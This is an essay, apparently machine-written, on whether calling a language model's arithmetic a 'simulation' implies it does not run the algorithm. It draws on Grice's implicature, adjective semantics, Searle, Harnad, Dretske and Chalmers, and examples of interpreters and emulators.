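# Does saying that a model simulates an algorithm imply that it does not run it?

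## What "simulate" can mean, and what the word implies

A language model is a computer program that continues text using a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on examples. Given "27 + 35 =", it will usually reply "62". Two people who agree on all of this may still describe it differently. One says that the model added the numbers, while the other says that it only simulated adding them and therefore did not add them. People make the same inference about sorting, searching, planning and reasoning. Whether the inference is justified depends first on what the speaker means by "simulate". It also depends on facts about the network, which researchers can investigate, and on what it takes for a physical system to perform a computation, about which philosophers disagree.

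### Functions, algorithms and transformers

"Adding" can refer to a function or to an algorithm. In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. Addition pairs 27 and 35 with 62, but doesn't specify how to find 62. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and one function usually has many algorithms. Several different methods give 62 here. The column method that children learn adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 2, 3 and the carried 1 to get 6. Someone could also count up by one from 27, thirty-five times, or round 27 up to 30, add 35 and subtract 3. For whole numbers below 100, someone could also write out all 10,000 sums in advance and look up the right one.

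"The model adds" may mean that it computes the addition function, at least over some range of numbers, that it runs some algorithm for addition, or that it runs a particular one, such as the column method. One correct answer is weak evidence even for the claim about the function, since "27 + 35 = 62" may have appeared in the model's training text. Correct answers to thousands of sums absent from that text would support the claim well, but would not show which algorithm, if any, the model runs. People who argue over whether a model "really" adds are usually arguing about the algorithm.

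Current language models are typically transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer cuts the text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, each piece receives information from other pieces, with more coming from those whose numbers fit its own by a rule learned in training. The feed-forward part is a small network that processes each list separately. Both parts add their results to the existing lists, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. After the last layer, the transformer turns the last piece's list into a score for every possible next piece.

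A transformer's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. If a transformer that answers 27 + 35 is using the column method, something in its activations ought to correspond to the carried 1.

### Three senses of "simulate"

In the weakest sense, one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever route. This is output imitation. The book of 10,000 sums simulates a pupil with a pencil in this sense, as long as nobody asks it for 127 + 35. A speaker who says that a model simulates column addition, and means only this, has said that its answers agree with those of the column method. The model may be using a table, or counting, or indeed working in columns. (Cognitive scientists call systems that agree in their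 outputs weakly equivalent, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm.)

Scientists who simulate storms use the word in another sense, to mean modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that uses step-by-step methods to explore the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model, usually of a real system. The program takes the values of all the variables at one moment, calculates their values at the next, and repeats. For a severe storm, it treats the air as a continuous fluid, divides the space into small regions and updates the variables in each region at short intervals. The result is a numerical picture of the storm's course, which people use to learn about storms. Simulation in the sense of modelling does not require a computer. The same entry cites a definition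 by the philosopher Stephan Hartmann in which a simulation "imitates one process by another process", and gives the example of a working hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to study possible engineering works.

Modelling an addition would be odd but possible. A psychologist might write a program that represents a seven-year-old doing 27 + 35 on paper, with variables for the digits in each column and for the chance that the child forgets the carry. The program would occasionally output 52 instead of 62, which would make it a poor simulation of addition by the standard of output imitation, though it might be an excellent model of the child.

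Computer science has a stricter, exactly defined sense of the word, called step-for-step simulation. It applies to two machines, A and B, that each have a set of states and labelled moves between them. A simulation pairs states of A with states of B so that whenever A can move from a paired state, B can make a move with the same label from the partner state, and the two resulting states are also paired. If the machines start in paired states, B can therefore match every move A makes, however long A runs. The relation can hold in only one direction. For example, a calculator that can add and subtract simulates one that can only add, but not the reverse, because the simpler calculator has no move to match a subtraction. The definition does not depend on what the states are made of.

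A version for neural networks comes from Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*. They ask whether transformers can simulate algorithms on graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. One of their examples is Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. Their transformer runs in a loop, with each pass taking the previous pass's output as its input. Let h_F be one step of the algorithm and h_T the network that is meant to simulate it. The algorithm may work on whole numbers while the network works on arrays of real numbers, so the definition needs two translations: g_e encodes the algorithm's input for the network, and g_d decodes the network's output. The network simulates the step if

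h_F(x) = g_d(h_T(g_e(x))) for every input x,

and a transformer simulates an algorithm if it can simulate each of the algorithm's steps.

Column addition shows what this definition requires. Each step takes two digits and a carry and returns a digit and a new carry. To add 27 and 35, the first step takes 7, 5 and a carry of 0 and returns 2, carry 1. The second takes 2, 3 and a carry of 1 and returns 6, carry 0. A network that simulates the step has to give the right result for all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. A network that produced 62 without any intermediate state that decodes as "2, carry 1" would imitate the method's output but fail the definition.

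The definition constrains the result of each step, though, and leaves open what happens within it. A table with 200 entries would do for column addition. In Dijkstra's algorithm, one recurring step checks whether one distance is smaller than another. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis build this check out of an operation φ, standard in neural networks, that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. To test whether C is smaller than D, their network computes

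φ(D − C)/ε − φ(D − C − ε)/ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The result is 0 if D is no larger than C, 1 if D is larger by at least ε, and a fraction in between. An ordinary processor compares numbers quite differently, with logic gates acting on binary digits. Both count as performing the same step. Steps have smaller steps inside them, and anyone who claims that a network matches an algorithm step for step has chosen a level of detail at which to stop.

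The equation can also hold when a translation, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm's step. Suppose that g_e puts the input into the network's format, h_T passes on whatever it receives, and g_d undoes the encoding and then carries out the step. The equation holds for every x, though the network has only copied its input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis avoid this, since their encoder mainly arranges the values in a table and their decoder reads off the relevant columns. The equation does not require translations this simple, so anyone who applies the definition to a network that nobody designed for the purpose has to say which translations are allowed, and why.

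They open by speaking of the "execution" of graph algorithms by neural networks, and they group proofs of simulation with other results on whether networks can execute algorithms. For them, showing that a transformer simulates Dijkstra's algorithm is one way of showing that it can execute it. They choose the weights by hand, so the proofs concern what a transformer could do, not what a trained language model does.

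### Entailment and implicature

The everyday word "implies" covers two relations that philosophers of language distinguish: entailment and conversational implicature. One statement entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. For example, "The prime minister was assassinated" entails that the prime minister is dead. A conversational implicature is something a speaker communicates that is not part of what the words mean. H. P. Grice introduced the notion, and Blome-Tillmann repeats one of his examples in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*. Asked whether Karl is a good philosopher, someone answers that Karl has beautiful handwriting. The hearer concludes that Karl is no good at philosophy, although a brilliant philosopher could also have beautiful handwriting.

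Grice also proposed testing whether a speaker can cancel an implication without contradicting herself. She can cancel an implicature, as in "Karl has beautiful handwriting, and he is a brilliant philosopher too". Trying to cancel an entailment usually produces a contradiction, as in "John is a bachelor, but he is married". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which normally suggests that not all of them do. The speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradicting herself.

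The sentence "The network simulates the column algorithm, and in doing so runs it" is not contradictory. If "simulates" meant only imitating the algorithm's outputs, it would mean that the network's answers agree with those of the column method and that the network gets them by that method. If "simulates" means reproducing the algorithm step for step, the sentence is unsurprising, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis write as though something like it were true.

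With modelling, the verdict changes with the thing modelled. "The program simulates the flood, and in doing so floods the valley" is absurd, but the absurdity comes from what we know about programs and water. "The scale model simulates the currents in the bay, and in doing so moves water in currents" uses the verb in the same sense and is simply true. Some programs fall on both sides at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that simulates dropping objects at random onto a square with a circle drawn inside it. The share that lands in the circle is roughly π/4, so the count gives an estimate of π. Nothing falls onto anything, and yet someone who wanted an estimate of π now has one. (Some philosophers decline to call such programs simulations at all, because nobody uses them as stand-ins for the system under study.)

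So "simulate" does not by itself entail, in any of the three senses, that the thing simulated fails to happen. It often suggests this because, as Grice held, hearers expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires. "It adds" is shorter and more definite than "it simulates adding", so hearers will assume that a speaker who chooses the longer phrase has some reason to avoid the shorter one. Roundabout wording has the same effect. In another of Grice's examples, which Blome-Tillmann discusses, a speaker says that Frank produced sounds closely matching the score of a song, instead of saying that he sang it, and hearers infer that he sang badly. Saying that a model "produces outputs that match the sums" has much the same effect.

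The suggestion may also be weaker than people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who is asked whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and answers "Some athletes smoke", may convey only that she does not know. Likewise, a cautious speaker who has seen the model's answers may say "The model simulates addition" to convey only that she has no view on how it reaches them. That would often be the right thing to convey, because the answers reveal so little about the algorithm.

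Adding "only" changes what the sentence implies. "The network only simulates the column algorithm, and in doing so runs it" sounds contradictory, at least where running the algorithm is the alternative under discussion, because "only" rules that alternative out. A speaker who says "only simulates" has asserted that the network does not run the algorithm, and still needs a reason for thinking so. The fact that the network simulates the algorithm cannot be that reason unless some further argument connects simulating an algorithm with not running it.

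Such an argument might exist. Grice's cancellation test cannot rule it out, because the test relies on speakers noticing a contradiction, and some impossibilities are hard to notice. "Tom's age is 67, but not prime" is necessarily false but not incoherent, according to the same encyclopedia entry. Similarly, if a philosopher could prove that simulating a computation is never performing it, "simulates it and in doing so runs it" would always be false but would still sound fine. The test does show that knowing the language is not enough to settle the question.

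### Simulated algorithms and fake guns

The adjective "simulated" gives more support to the view that the model does not add. Nayak, Kowarsky and colleagues, in *A Dictionary of Nonsubsective Adjectives*, define it as "not genuine or real; being an imitation of the genuine article". If that is what the word means, simulated addition is not addition, just as a fake gun is not a gun.

Linguists classify adjectives by what they imply about the noun they modify. Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee reviewed this classification in 1995, and Partee's *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (2007) sets it out again. With an intersective adjective, such as "carnivorous", both words apply, so a carnivorous mammal is carnivorous and is a mammal. A subsective adjective guarantees only the noun. For example, a skilful surgeon is a surgeon but may not be a skilful violinist. "Alleged" guarantees neither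 the noun nor its absence, since an alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer. Privative adjectives, such as "counterfeit" and "fake", exclude the noun, so on the standard view a counterfeit banknote is not a banknote. *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, by Pavlick and Callison-Burch, lists "simulated" as privative. Nayak and colleagues had found the word with a classifier, a program that searched a large body of text for likely candidates, and Pavlick and Callison-Burch classed it as privative from their own reading of the literature.

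People's judgments are less orderly than the classification. Pavlick and Callison-Burch took sentences containing each of 60 such adjectives, deleted the adjective, and asked five people per pair whether the longer sentence made the shorter one likely to be true. The theory predicts contradictions for privative adjectives, but surprisingly often people judged that the shorter sentence followed. For example, a man who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, but a prisoner who went through a mock execution did not go through an execution. Pavlick and Callison-Burch explain the difference by the property that matters in each case. A mock debate contains real arguments, but nobody dies in a mock execution. They also suggest that some of the contradictions people do perceive may be implicatures, because a speaker who knows that an ID is fake ought to mention it. They did not test this,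 and their annotators judged whole sentences, which is a different task from judging whether a mock debate is a debate.

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) report judgments on that more direct question in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*. People never count a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill, but they typically count a fake watch as a watch. Context can also affect the judgment. A fake crowd may count as a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but less readily if it consists of painted dummies on a film set. People leaned towards "probably yes" on the question in the title.

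Partee goes further and argues that no adjective is privative. Her main puzzle is the question "Is that gun real or fake?" If "gun" already excluded fake guns, the question would make no sense, and "real gun" would always be redundant. She proposes that "fake" and "real" lead hearers to broaden the noun's meaning to cover both kinds, so a fake gun is a gun in the broader sense. She finds independent evidence in Polish, where speakers can move some adjectives away from their nouns, to the other end of the sentence. The adjectives for "counterfeit" and "imaginary" allow this, as ordinary adjectives like "large" do, but those for "alleged" and "potential" do not. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, rejects her proposal and defends a simpler account, in which a fake P is something that is not a P but is intended to resemble one.

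Partee's account does not support the claim that the model adds. In "a fake gun is not a gun", she takes the first "gun" in a stretched sense and the second in the normal one, so the sentence is true on her account too. If "simulated" behaves like "fake", simulated addition is not addition in the normal sense, whichever of the two linguists is right. But it is doubtful that "simulated" does behave like "fake", because "simulate" in computer science is a technical term whose definition does not include being an imitation or failing to be genuine.

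The contrast between the debate and the execution is more useful here than the classification because it draws attention to which property must be present. An algorithm is a procedure, so running one presumably requires that its steps take place. Matching its outputs doesn't guarantee that they do. No carrying takes place in the book of sums, just as no death takes place in the mock execution, though another system with the same outputs might carry. A model of a pupil represents the carrying, and people dispute whether representing a step on a computer can amount to taking it. In a step-for-step simulation, every step has a counterpart with the right result, which looks much more like the mock debate. A critic can still reply that counterparts of steps are not themselves steps, or that the match exists only because somebody chose a convenient translation.

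Philosophers and computer scientists have defended three answers. The first is that simulating a process, whether a storm or a computation, is never enough to carry it out, so a model's success as a simulator is no reason to say that it computes or reasons. The second is that computation is a special case, because a computation is a pattern of states and transitions, and anything that reproduces the pattern performs the computation. The third is that it depends on the system. A model runs an algorithm if its internal steps match the algorithm's, but it may be doing something else if only its outputs match.

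## The view that simulating is not doing

The philosopher John Searle gave the first answer its best-known defence in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

### Fires, rainstorms and a locked room

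Near the end of the paper, Searle argues that people who think running a program could be enough for understanding confuse simulation with duplication. Simulating a thing takes only "the right input and output and a program in the middle", while duplicating it takes something with the same causal powers. He thinks the idea that a program could be enough should have looked suspicious from the start, because computers simulate many things besides minds. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to destroy any houses or a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Similarly, he points out that simulating lactation or photosynthesis produces no milk or sugar.

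The comparison shows only that simulating a thing is sometimes not enough to produce it. Someone can agree about fires and still think that understanding is an exception. But Searle thinks he has already dealt with understanding earlier in the paper, with the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a story, another is a list of questions about it, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has followed the whole program without understanding the story, and he still wouldn't understand it if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head. A computer running the same program has nothing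 that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

Searle accepts that the man in the room runs the program. He writes that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, the man is "simply an instantiation of the computer program". He also warns that his point is not that two machines can give the same outputs while working on different principles. The man works on exactly the right principles, and the example depends on this because it is meant to show that the program can run, step for step, with no understanding anywhere.

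Suppose the slips of paper had addition problems on them in Chinese numerals, and the rules were those of column addition. The man would write and carry the correct digits without knowing that they were numerals or that he was adding. He would still be working through the column method, just as he worked through the story program.

Searle's own view of arithmetic is less clear. He writes that if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer will type "4" but will have no idea that "4" means 4. He also says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality". Intentionality is the feature of mental states that makes them about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* goes further when it explains weak AI, and counts a computer's apparent calculation as merely "as-if calculation". That is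 hard to reconcile with the remark about the adding machine, unless a machine can have calculating capacities and never calculate. Elsewhere in his paper, though, Searle says that a computer's operations "aren't even symbol manipulations", since its symbols don't symbolise anything. A reader who took this literally might well conclude that computers don't calculate.

### Harnad's furnace and planets

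In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind. Harnad agrees that computers can model almost any physical system, and that a good model can fully explain how the system works. But he denies that the model thereby has the system's properties. A computed furnace can heat a simulated house but not a real one. A synthetic heart pumps blood, but a computational heart pumps nothing, however faithfully it represents the workings of a real one.

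Harnad's most careful example is the solar system. A computer can approximate the motions of the sun and planets, including the effects of gravity, as closely as anyone likes. But nothing in the computer orbits anything or exerts the gravitational pull that the program describes. The computer does have a causal structure, since it is a physical object in which some events cause others, but Harnad calls this the "wrong" causal structure for planetary motion. The differential equations that describe the working hardware are different from those that describe the planets.

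Harnad says the computer and the planets still share what he calls formal mirroring. People can systematically interpret the computer's symbols and operations as standing for things and events in the solar system. He compares this with the equation x² + y² = r², which exactly captures the structure of a circle but isn't round. A virtual-reality display might make the simulated planets appear to move, but the illusion would end when the viewer took off the goggles.

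Harnad explains that people think minds are different because only the thinker can observe thinking. An outsider can check that nothing moves in a simulated solar system, but not whether a simulated mind feels anything. He holds that thinking feels like something, and that this feeling may depend on physical processes, as heat does, rather than on the program. These processes need not be the brain's own, so his argument doesn't require a thinking machine to contain anything like neurons. His main complaint against Chalmers is that Chalmers assumes feeling doesn't depend on physical processes in this way.

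### What the argument needs

Both men's arguments fit the following pattern:

1. A computer simulation of a process reproduces the process's pattern of steps.
2. Reproducing the pattern does not by itself reproduce any property that the process has beyond the pattern.
3. The process has some such property, and without it would not be that process.
4. Therefore, simulating the process is not enough to make it happen.

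The first premise is a generous assumption, since a program that only imitates outputs may not reproduce the steps. Searle supports the second by pointing out that the same program can run on machines made of very different materials. He cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. If two machines run the same program and only one gets hot, running the program doesn't guarantee heat.

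Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which needs separate support for each kind of process. A fire gives off heat, and planetary motion requires bodies that move. Chalmers himself accepts that digestion depends on a particular chemistry and that flying depends on height. For understanding, Searle's extra property is intentionality and Harnad's is feeling, while Chalmers replies that a mind needs only the right pattern of causal interaction. Reasoning may be similar to understanding in this respect. If reasoning requires grasping what the premises of an argument mean, the third premise could be true of reasoning. This is one way to defend the claim that language models only simulate reasoning.

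The third premise looks false for algorithms. Carrying out column addition requires its steps to happen in the right order, each leading to the next. A pupil can do this with a pencil and a machine with electric charges, although the materials have little in common. Searle comes close to admitting this when he says that formal properties have no causal powers of their own except the power, in a running machine, "to produce the next stage of the formalism". He means this as a limitation, because producing the next stage isn't understanding. But running an algorithm consists of producing one stage after another.

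A defender might answer that even an algorithm needs more than a pattern, since a textbook can show every digit and carry of a worked sum without adding anything. This seems right, and it is a good reason to require that the steps actually take place and cause one another. A running computer can meet that requirement, though, because its earlier states cause its later ones. The textbook sum is more like Harnad's equation for the circle, which is written on a page and carries out no steps.

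Harnad says that computers run algorithms. Desk calculators, he writes, "implement numerical algorithms", and the computer that simulates the planets is "executing a certain algorithm". But he denies that executing it amounts to planetary motion, and he says the same of heating and cognition. His argument depends on the computer running the algorithm, because he is contrasting two real physical processes, hardware carrying out a computation and planets going round the sun.

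But he grants only that the computer runs the algorithm it is executing, which may differ from the one it is representing. When the psychologist's program models a seven-year-old doing a sum on paper, the computer certainly executes that program. Whether it also performs column addition depends on what the program does when it represents the child carrying a 1. The program might work out the carry from the digits, or it might pick a likely answer from a list of mistakes that children make. Similarly, a language model's hardware certainly executes the network's multiplications and additions, but the examples of furnaces and planets can't show whether it thereby also carries out the column method on 27 and 35.

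Searle's admission that machines run programs is even less useful here, because he thinks running a program is extremely easy. He says that his stomach, at some level of description, runs any number of programs. If he is right, a language model may run the column method, but his stomach may run it too, so this answer would satisfy few people who ask about the model.

### Dretske on whether calculators add

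The philosopher Fred Dretske offered an argument that does apply to arithmetic. In *Machines and the mental* (1985), he argued that a calculator does not itself add, because its numerals mean something only to the people who use it. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he similarly claimed that computers don't deal with numerical information "in the true sense", because symbols count as information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them.

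What would make a symbol mean something to the machine? Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, a debate they first held at a conference in 1991, discuss Dretske's answer, which is a causal connection between the symbol and the thing it signifies. A person's belief that dogs are animals is about dogs because the sight or sound of real dogs produced it, or could have done. A computer can store a line of code that people read as "dogs are animals", but no dog has any such effect on the symbols in it. Applied to arithmetic, the argument runs:

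1. To add is to do something with numbers, and moving marks around is not enough.
2. A system does something with numbers only if its symbols mean numbers to the system itself.
3. Symbols mean something to a system only if suitable causal connections link them to what they signify.
4. A calculator's numerals have no such connections and mean numbers only to its users.
5. Therefore, a calculator does not add, although people add with its help.

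Dretske has some reason to think that addition requires meaning as well as a pattern of steps. Suppose a device displays 5 whenever someone enters 2 and 3, and gives the expected sum for every other pair. If each numeral n instead stands for 2 to the power n, the user has entered 4 and 8, the device has displayed 32, and it multiplies. The machinery is the same on both readings, so something else must determine whether the device adds or multiplies, and how users read the numerals is an obvious candidate.

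However, a person can accept Dretske's argument and still say that the machine runs the column method, denying only that running it amounts to adding numbers. Someone can state the method entirely in terms of marks: where a 7 stands above a 5, write a 2 and put a 1 at the top of the next column. Harnad defines computation in this way, as the manipulation of symbols by rules that depend on their shapes and not on their meanings. A machine can follow such rules whatever the marks mean, even if they mean nothing.

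Hauser objects that the causal theory of meaning has awkward results for people with limited senses. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and he thinks it would be absurd to say that most of the words in Helen Keller's books meant nothing to her. (Rapaport, who is sympathetic, notes that Keller did have causal contact with the world through touch.) Numbers are harder still for the theory, because nobody sees or hears a number. Dretske could reply that a symbol means two if its user can reliably apply it to pairs of things, as people do when they count. But Hauser observes that a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count breaths, or the carries in mental addition. He argues that if this is enough contact to give the person's symbols meaning, counting key presses should be enough for a calculator's.

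Rapaport objects that ordinary pocket calculators can't count key presses. He prefers to say that a calculator links the numerals on its buttons and display with numbers, in the form of data structures inside it. He concedes that these structures might be just more numerals. Searle would certainly say they are, since he objects that computers contain only more symbols. Rapaport doesn't think the concession matters. In *Syntactic semantics* (1988), which answers both Searle and Dretske, he argues that the kind of meaning needed to understand language is itself a matter of manipulating symbols. Anyone who finds the Chinese room convincing will reject that, so Rapaport's argument doesn't refute Dretske.

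Dretske's argument still can't support the usual complaint about language models. As Hauser reports it, the conclusion is that none of the symbols in present-day computers signify anything to those computers, including the symbols in pocket calculators, spreadsheets and payroll machines. People who say that a language model only simulates adding usually mean to contrast it with devices like these, which they think really add, but if the argument succeeds, these devices don't add either.

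In another of his examples, Hauser imagines programming his laptop to emulate his pocket calculator, so that it computes the same arithmetical functions by the same procedures. He says it would be odd to hold that one of them calculates and the other doesn't. Rapaport agrees that both do, because he thinks that anything that executes an algorithm for calculating can be said to calculate. Dretske's argument implies that neither does. None of the three gives a reason to think that simulating another machine stops the laptop from calculating.

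The argument could count some machines as adding and others as not. Dretske requires that some of a system's symbols be, in the words Hauser quotes, "actual signs of the conditions they signify". A robot that produces a "2" whenever its camera shows it two objects might meet this condition where a pocket calculator fails, and so might a language model connected to a camera. But this would separate machines by their connections to the world, not by how they work out sums. By this test, a network that carried out every step of the column method but had no camera would not add, while one that looked up its answers in a table might, if it had a camera.

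## The view that simulating a computation is performing it

Dretske's test depends on what a machine's symbols mean. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) leaves meaning out and considers only how a machine's parts act on one another. In his view, a physical system performs a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

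One of Chalmers's reasons is that the symbols in some computations mean nothing. A Turing machine is a device that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. If someone filled in the table at random, the symbols would have no sensible interpretation, but a device that followed the table would still differ from one that didn't. Chalmers thinks that an account of running a computation has to cover these machines, and that it will then also cover machines whose symbols have meaning.

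### Causal topology and organizational invariants

Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. It includes which parts affect which others, and how, but not what the parts are made of or the way the effects travel. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the causal topology. Chalmers's examples of such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

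Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane stops flying when it lands, even if its parts still affect one another in the same way. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. A tube of toothpaste stops being one if someone squashes it into a ball or replaces the toothpaste with peanut butter.

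Chalmers uses this distinction to answer people who say that a computer model of a mind is just a simulation. He argues that a running simulation is a physical system with its own internal dynamics, and that a well-designed one can share the causal topology of the thing it models. If it does, it has all of that thing's organizational invariants. It replicates those properties and merely simulates the others. Being a hurricane, for example, is not an organizational invariant, because a hurricane needs wind and air.

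The test is whether a simulation has a property because it preserves the pattern of what it simulates. A laptop simulating a fire gets warm, but it would get about as warm simulating a snowstorm, so its warmth doesn't come from preserving the fire's pattern. Chalmers makes a similar point about digestion. Every instance of digestion performs some computation, as every physical process does, but his workstation could perform the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion.

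### The argument applied to algorithms

Chalmers is mainly interested in minds, but his test has a direct consequence for algorithms:

1. A system follows an algorithm if the algorithm's steps take place in it in the right order, with earlier states bringing about later ones.
2. Whether this happens depends only on the system's causal topology, at the level of detail at which the algorithm describes its steps.
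3. So following an algorithm is an organizational invariant.
4. A simulation that preserves the causal topology at that level preserves the organizational invariants that depend on it.
5. Therefore, such a simulation follows the algorithm.

We can check the second premise without relying on Chalmers's definition of performing a computation, which might make the argument look circular because it already refers to causal structure. A brass adding machine might have a wheel for each column and a lever that turns the next wheel whenever there is a carry. If someone moved it to another room, built it at twice the size, or replaced the lever with a wire and a small motor, it would still add column by column. If someone instead removed the lever and hired a clerk to set the wheels from a book of sums, the wheels would show the same totals, but the machine would no longer use the column method. In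 each case, our judgment about the method changes only when the causal pattern does.

Chalmers makes an exception for properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings. For example, a system that knows it is raining would stop knowing this if someone moved it to a place where it wasn't raining, even if nothing inside the system changed. If meaning depends on the surroundings too, as Dretske thought, causal topology can't guarantee that a machine's numerals mean numbers.

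### The further claim about minds

Chalmers argues that most mental properties are organizational invariants, so a computer with the same fine-grained causal topology as a brain would have a mind. For belief, learning and perception, he relies on the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. Systems with the same topology have states with the same roles, so they share these properties.

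That doesn't work for conscious experience, because having an experience is a matter of how something feels. Chalmers offers a thought experiment for this case. He supposes that a brain and a silicon system have the same causal topology but different experiences. Someone could gradually turn the brain into the silicon system by replacing neurons with chips that do the same job. Two systems along the way would differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences, say of red and of blue. If the silicon version of the differing circuit were installed next to the neural one, with a switch between them, flipping the switch would change the experience from red to blue and back. But the causal topology would stay the same, so the change could not affect the person's thinking or behaviour. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the brain and the silicon system would have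 the same experiences.

A critic could agree that the person would never notice but deny that this is absurd. The argument also works only if a computer can capture whatever matters in the brain's continuous quantities. Chalmers thinks it can, because noise in the brain would swamp any very small difference, such as one in the tenth decimal place. In a note added in 2011, he limited the claim to what the laws of nature guarantee, since he thinks a system with the same organization but no consciousness is still possible in a broader sense.

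The argument about algorithms doesn't depend on these assumptions about minds. Column addition consists of discrete steps, the algorithm specifies which steps matter, and nobody thinks that carrying a 1 has to feel like anything. Harnad, who points out that a simulated furnace doesn't heat a real house, rejects the claim about minds but agrees that computers run algorithms.

The argument extends to reasoning if reasoning consists only of moving between states with the right causal roles. If reasoning also requires a conscious grasp of the premises, the argument extends to it only if the further claim about minds is true.

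### Interpreters, emulators and universal machines

Programmers often make one machine simulate another. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out one by one. An emulator makes one kind of computer behave like another, and Hauser imagined his laptop emulating his calculator in this way. Programmers call the simulating machine the host and the simulated program or machine the guest, and they normally say that the guest program runs.

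For example, a three-line program could work out the units column of 27 + 35:

1. sum = 7 + 5
2. carry = 1 if sum is more than 9, otherwise 0
3. digit = sum − 10 × carry

A simple interpreter keeps the number of the next line in a counter. It fetches that line, works out the value on the right, stores the value under the name on the left and adds 1 to the counter. It repeats this until there are no lines left.

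| Counter | What the interpreter does | Stored values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 7 and 5, stores the result as "sum" | sum = 12 |
| 2 | compares sum with 9, stores the result as "carry" | sum = 12, carry = 1 |
| 3 | subtracts 10 × carry from sum, stores the result as "digit" | sum = 12, carry = 1, digit = 2 |

The host certainly performs the interpreter's own algorithm of fetching, evaluating, storing and moving on, and would do the same if the three lines were about chess. By Chalmers's test it also performs the three-line program, because the three steps happen in order and the later ones depend on the stored results of the earlier ones. An engineer could check this by changing the stored carry from 1 to 0 just before line 3. The digit would come out as 12 instead of 2, as line 3 requires.

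Whether the guest performs the program too depends on what "guest" means. The three lines of text perform nothing, and Chalmers distinguishes a program, which is a syntactic object, from its implementation, which is a physical system. But "guest" can also mean the stored values together with their effects on one another. In that sense both the guest and the host perform the program, because the guest is part of what happens in the host. Chalmers accepts that one object can perform several computations. He writes that the computer on his desk is running a text editor and a clock program, along with various parts of each, and that whether it runs any particular computation is an objective matter.

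Chalmers says something similar about the Chinese room. If the man memorises the rules, two computational systems occupy one head, and he thinks the second understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle would reject this, but in the version with addition problems, the column method runs regardless of who is right about understanding.

Turing's universal machine is a more general example, since it can read any other Turing machine's table from its tape and follow it. If simulating a computation were never performing it, the universal machine would perform only one computation, following tables, whatever table was on its tape. The processor in an ordinary computer works in much the same way, fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out. Someone who denies that interpreters run their guest programs therefore has to explain how programmable computers run any programs.

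This doesn't prove Chalmers right. Programmers mostly care about getting the right results and may use "run" loosely. Some emulators also replace whole routines of the guest with faster ones written for the host, and while one of these runs, the host isn't following the guest's steps. But in the three-line example, the intermediate values are present, and each is used as the program specifies.

### Running a parallel program on a serial machine

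Many systems, including brains, do many things at once, while a simple processor does one thing at a time. When such a processor simulates one of these systems, does it preserve the system's causal pattern?

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, describe a system that is small enough to check by hand. It has two internal values, x and y, each 0 or 1, and receives an input u, also 0 or 1, at every tick. It updates both values at once:

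new x = y
new y = x, flipped if u is 1

Suppose x is 1, y is 0 and the input is 0. After one tick, x should be 0 and y should be 1. A serial host that copies y into x first overwrites the old x before it works out the new y, so both values end up as 0. A programmer can fix this by having the host save the old x in a spare memory location, copy y into x, and then work out the new y from the saved value. After each full round, the host's x and y match the guest's.

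During a round, however, the host passes through a state in which x is new and y is still old. The guest has no such state, and it has nothing corresponding to the spare location. So the host preserves the guest's pattern from one round to the next, but not within a round. For an algorithm, matching the rounds should be enough, because these rules specify only what each update must produce. If an algorithm also had to finish within a certain time, a slow serial host could reproduce every update and still fail.

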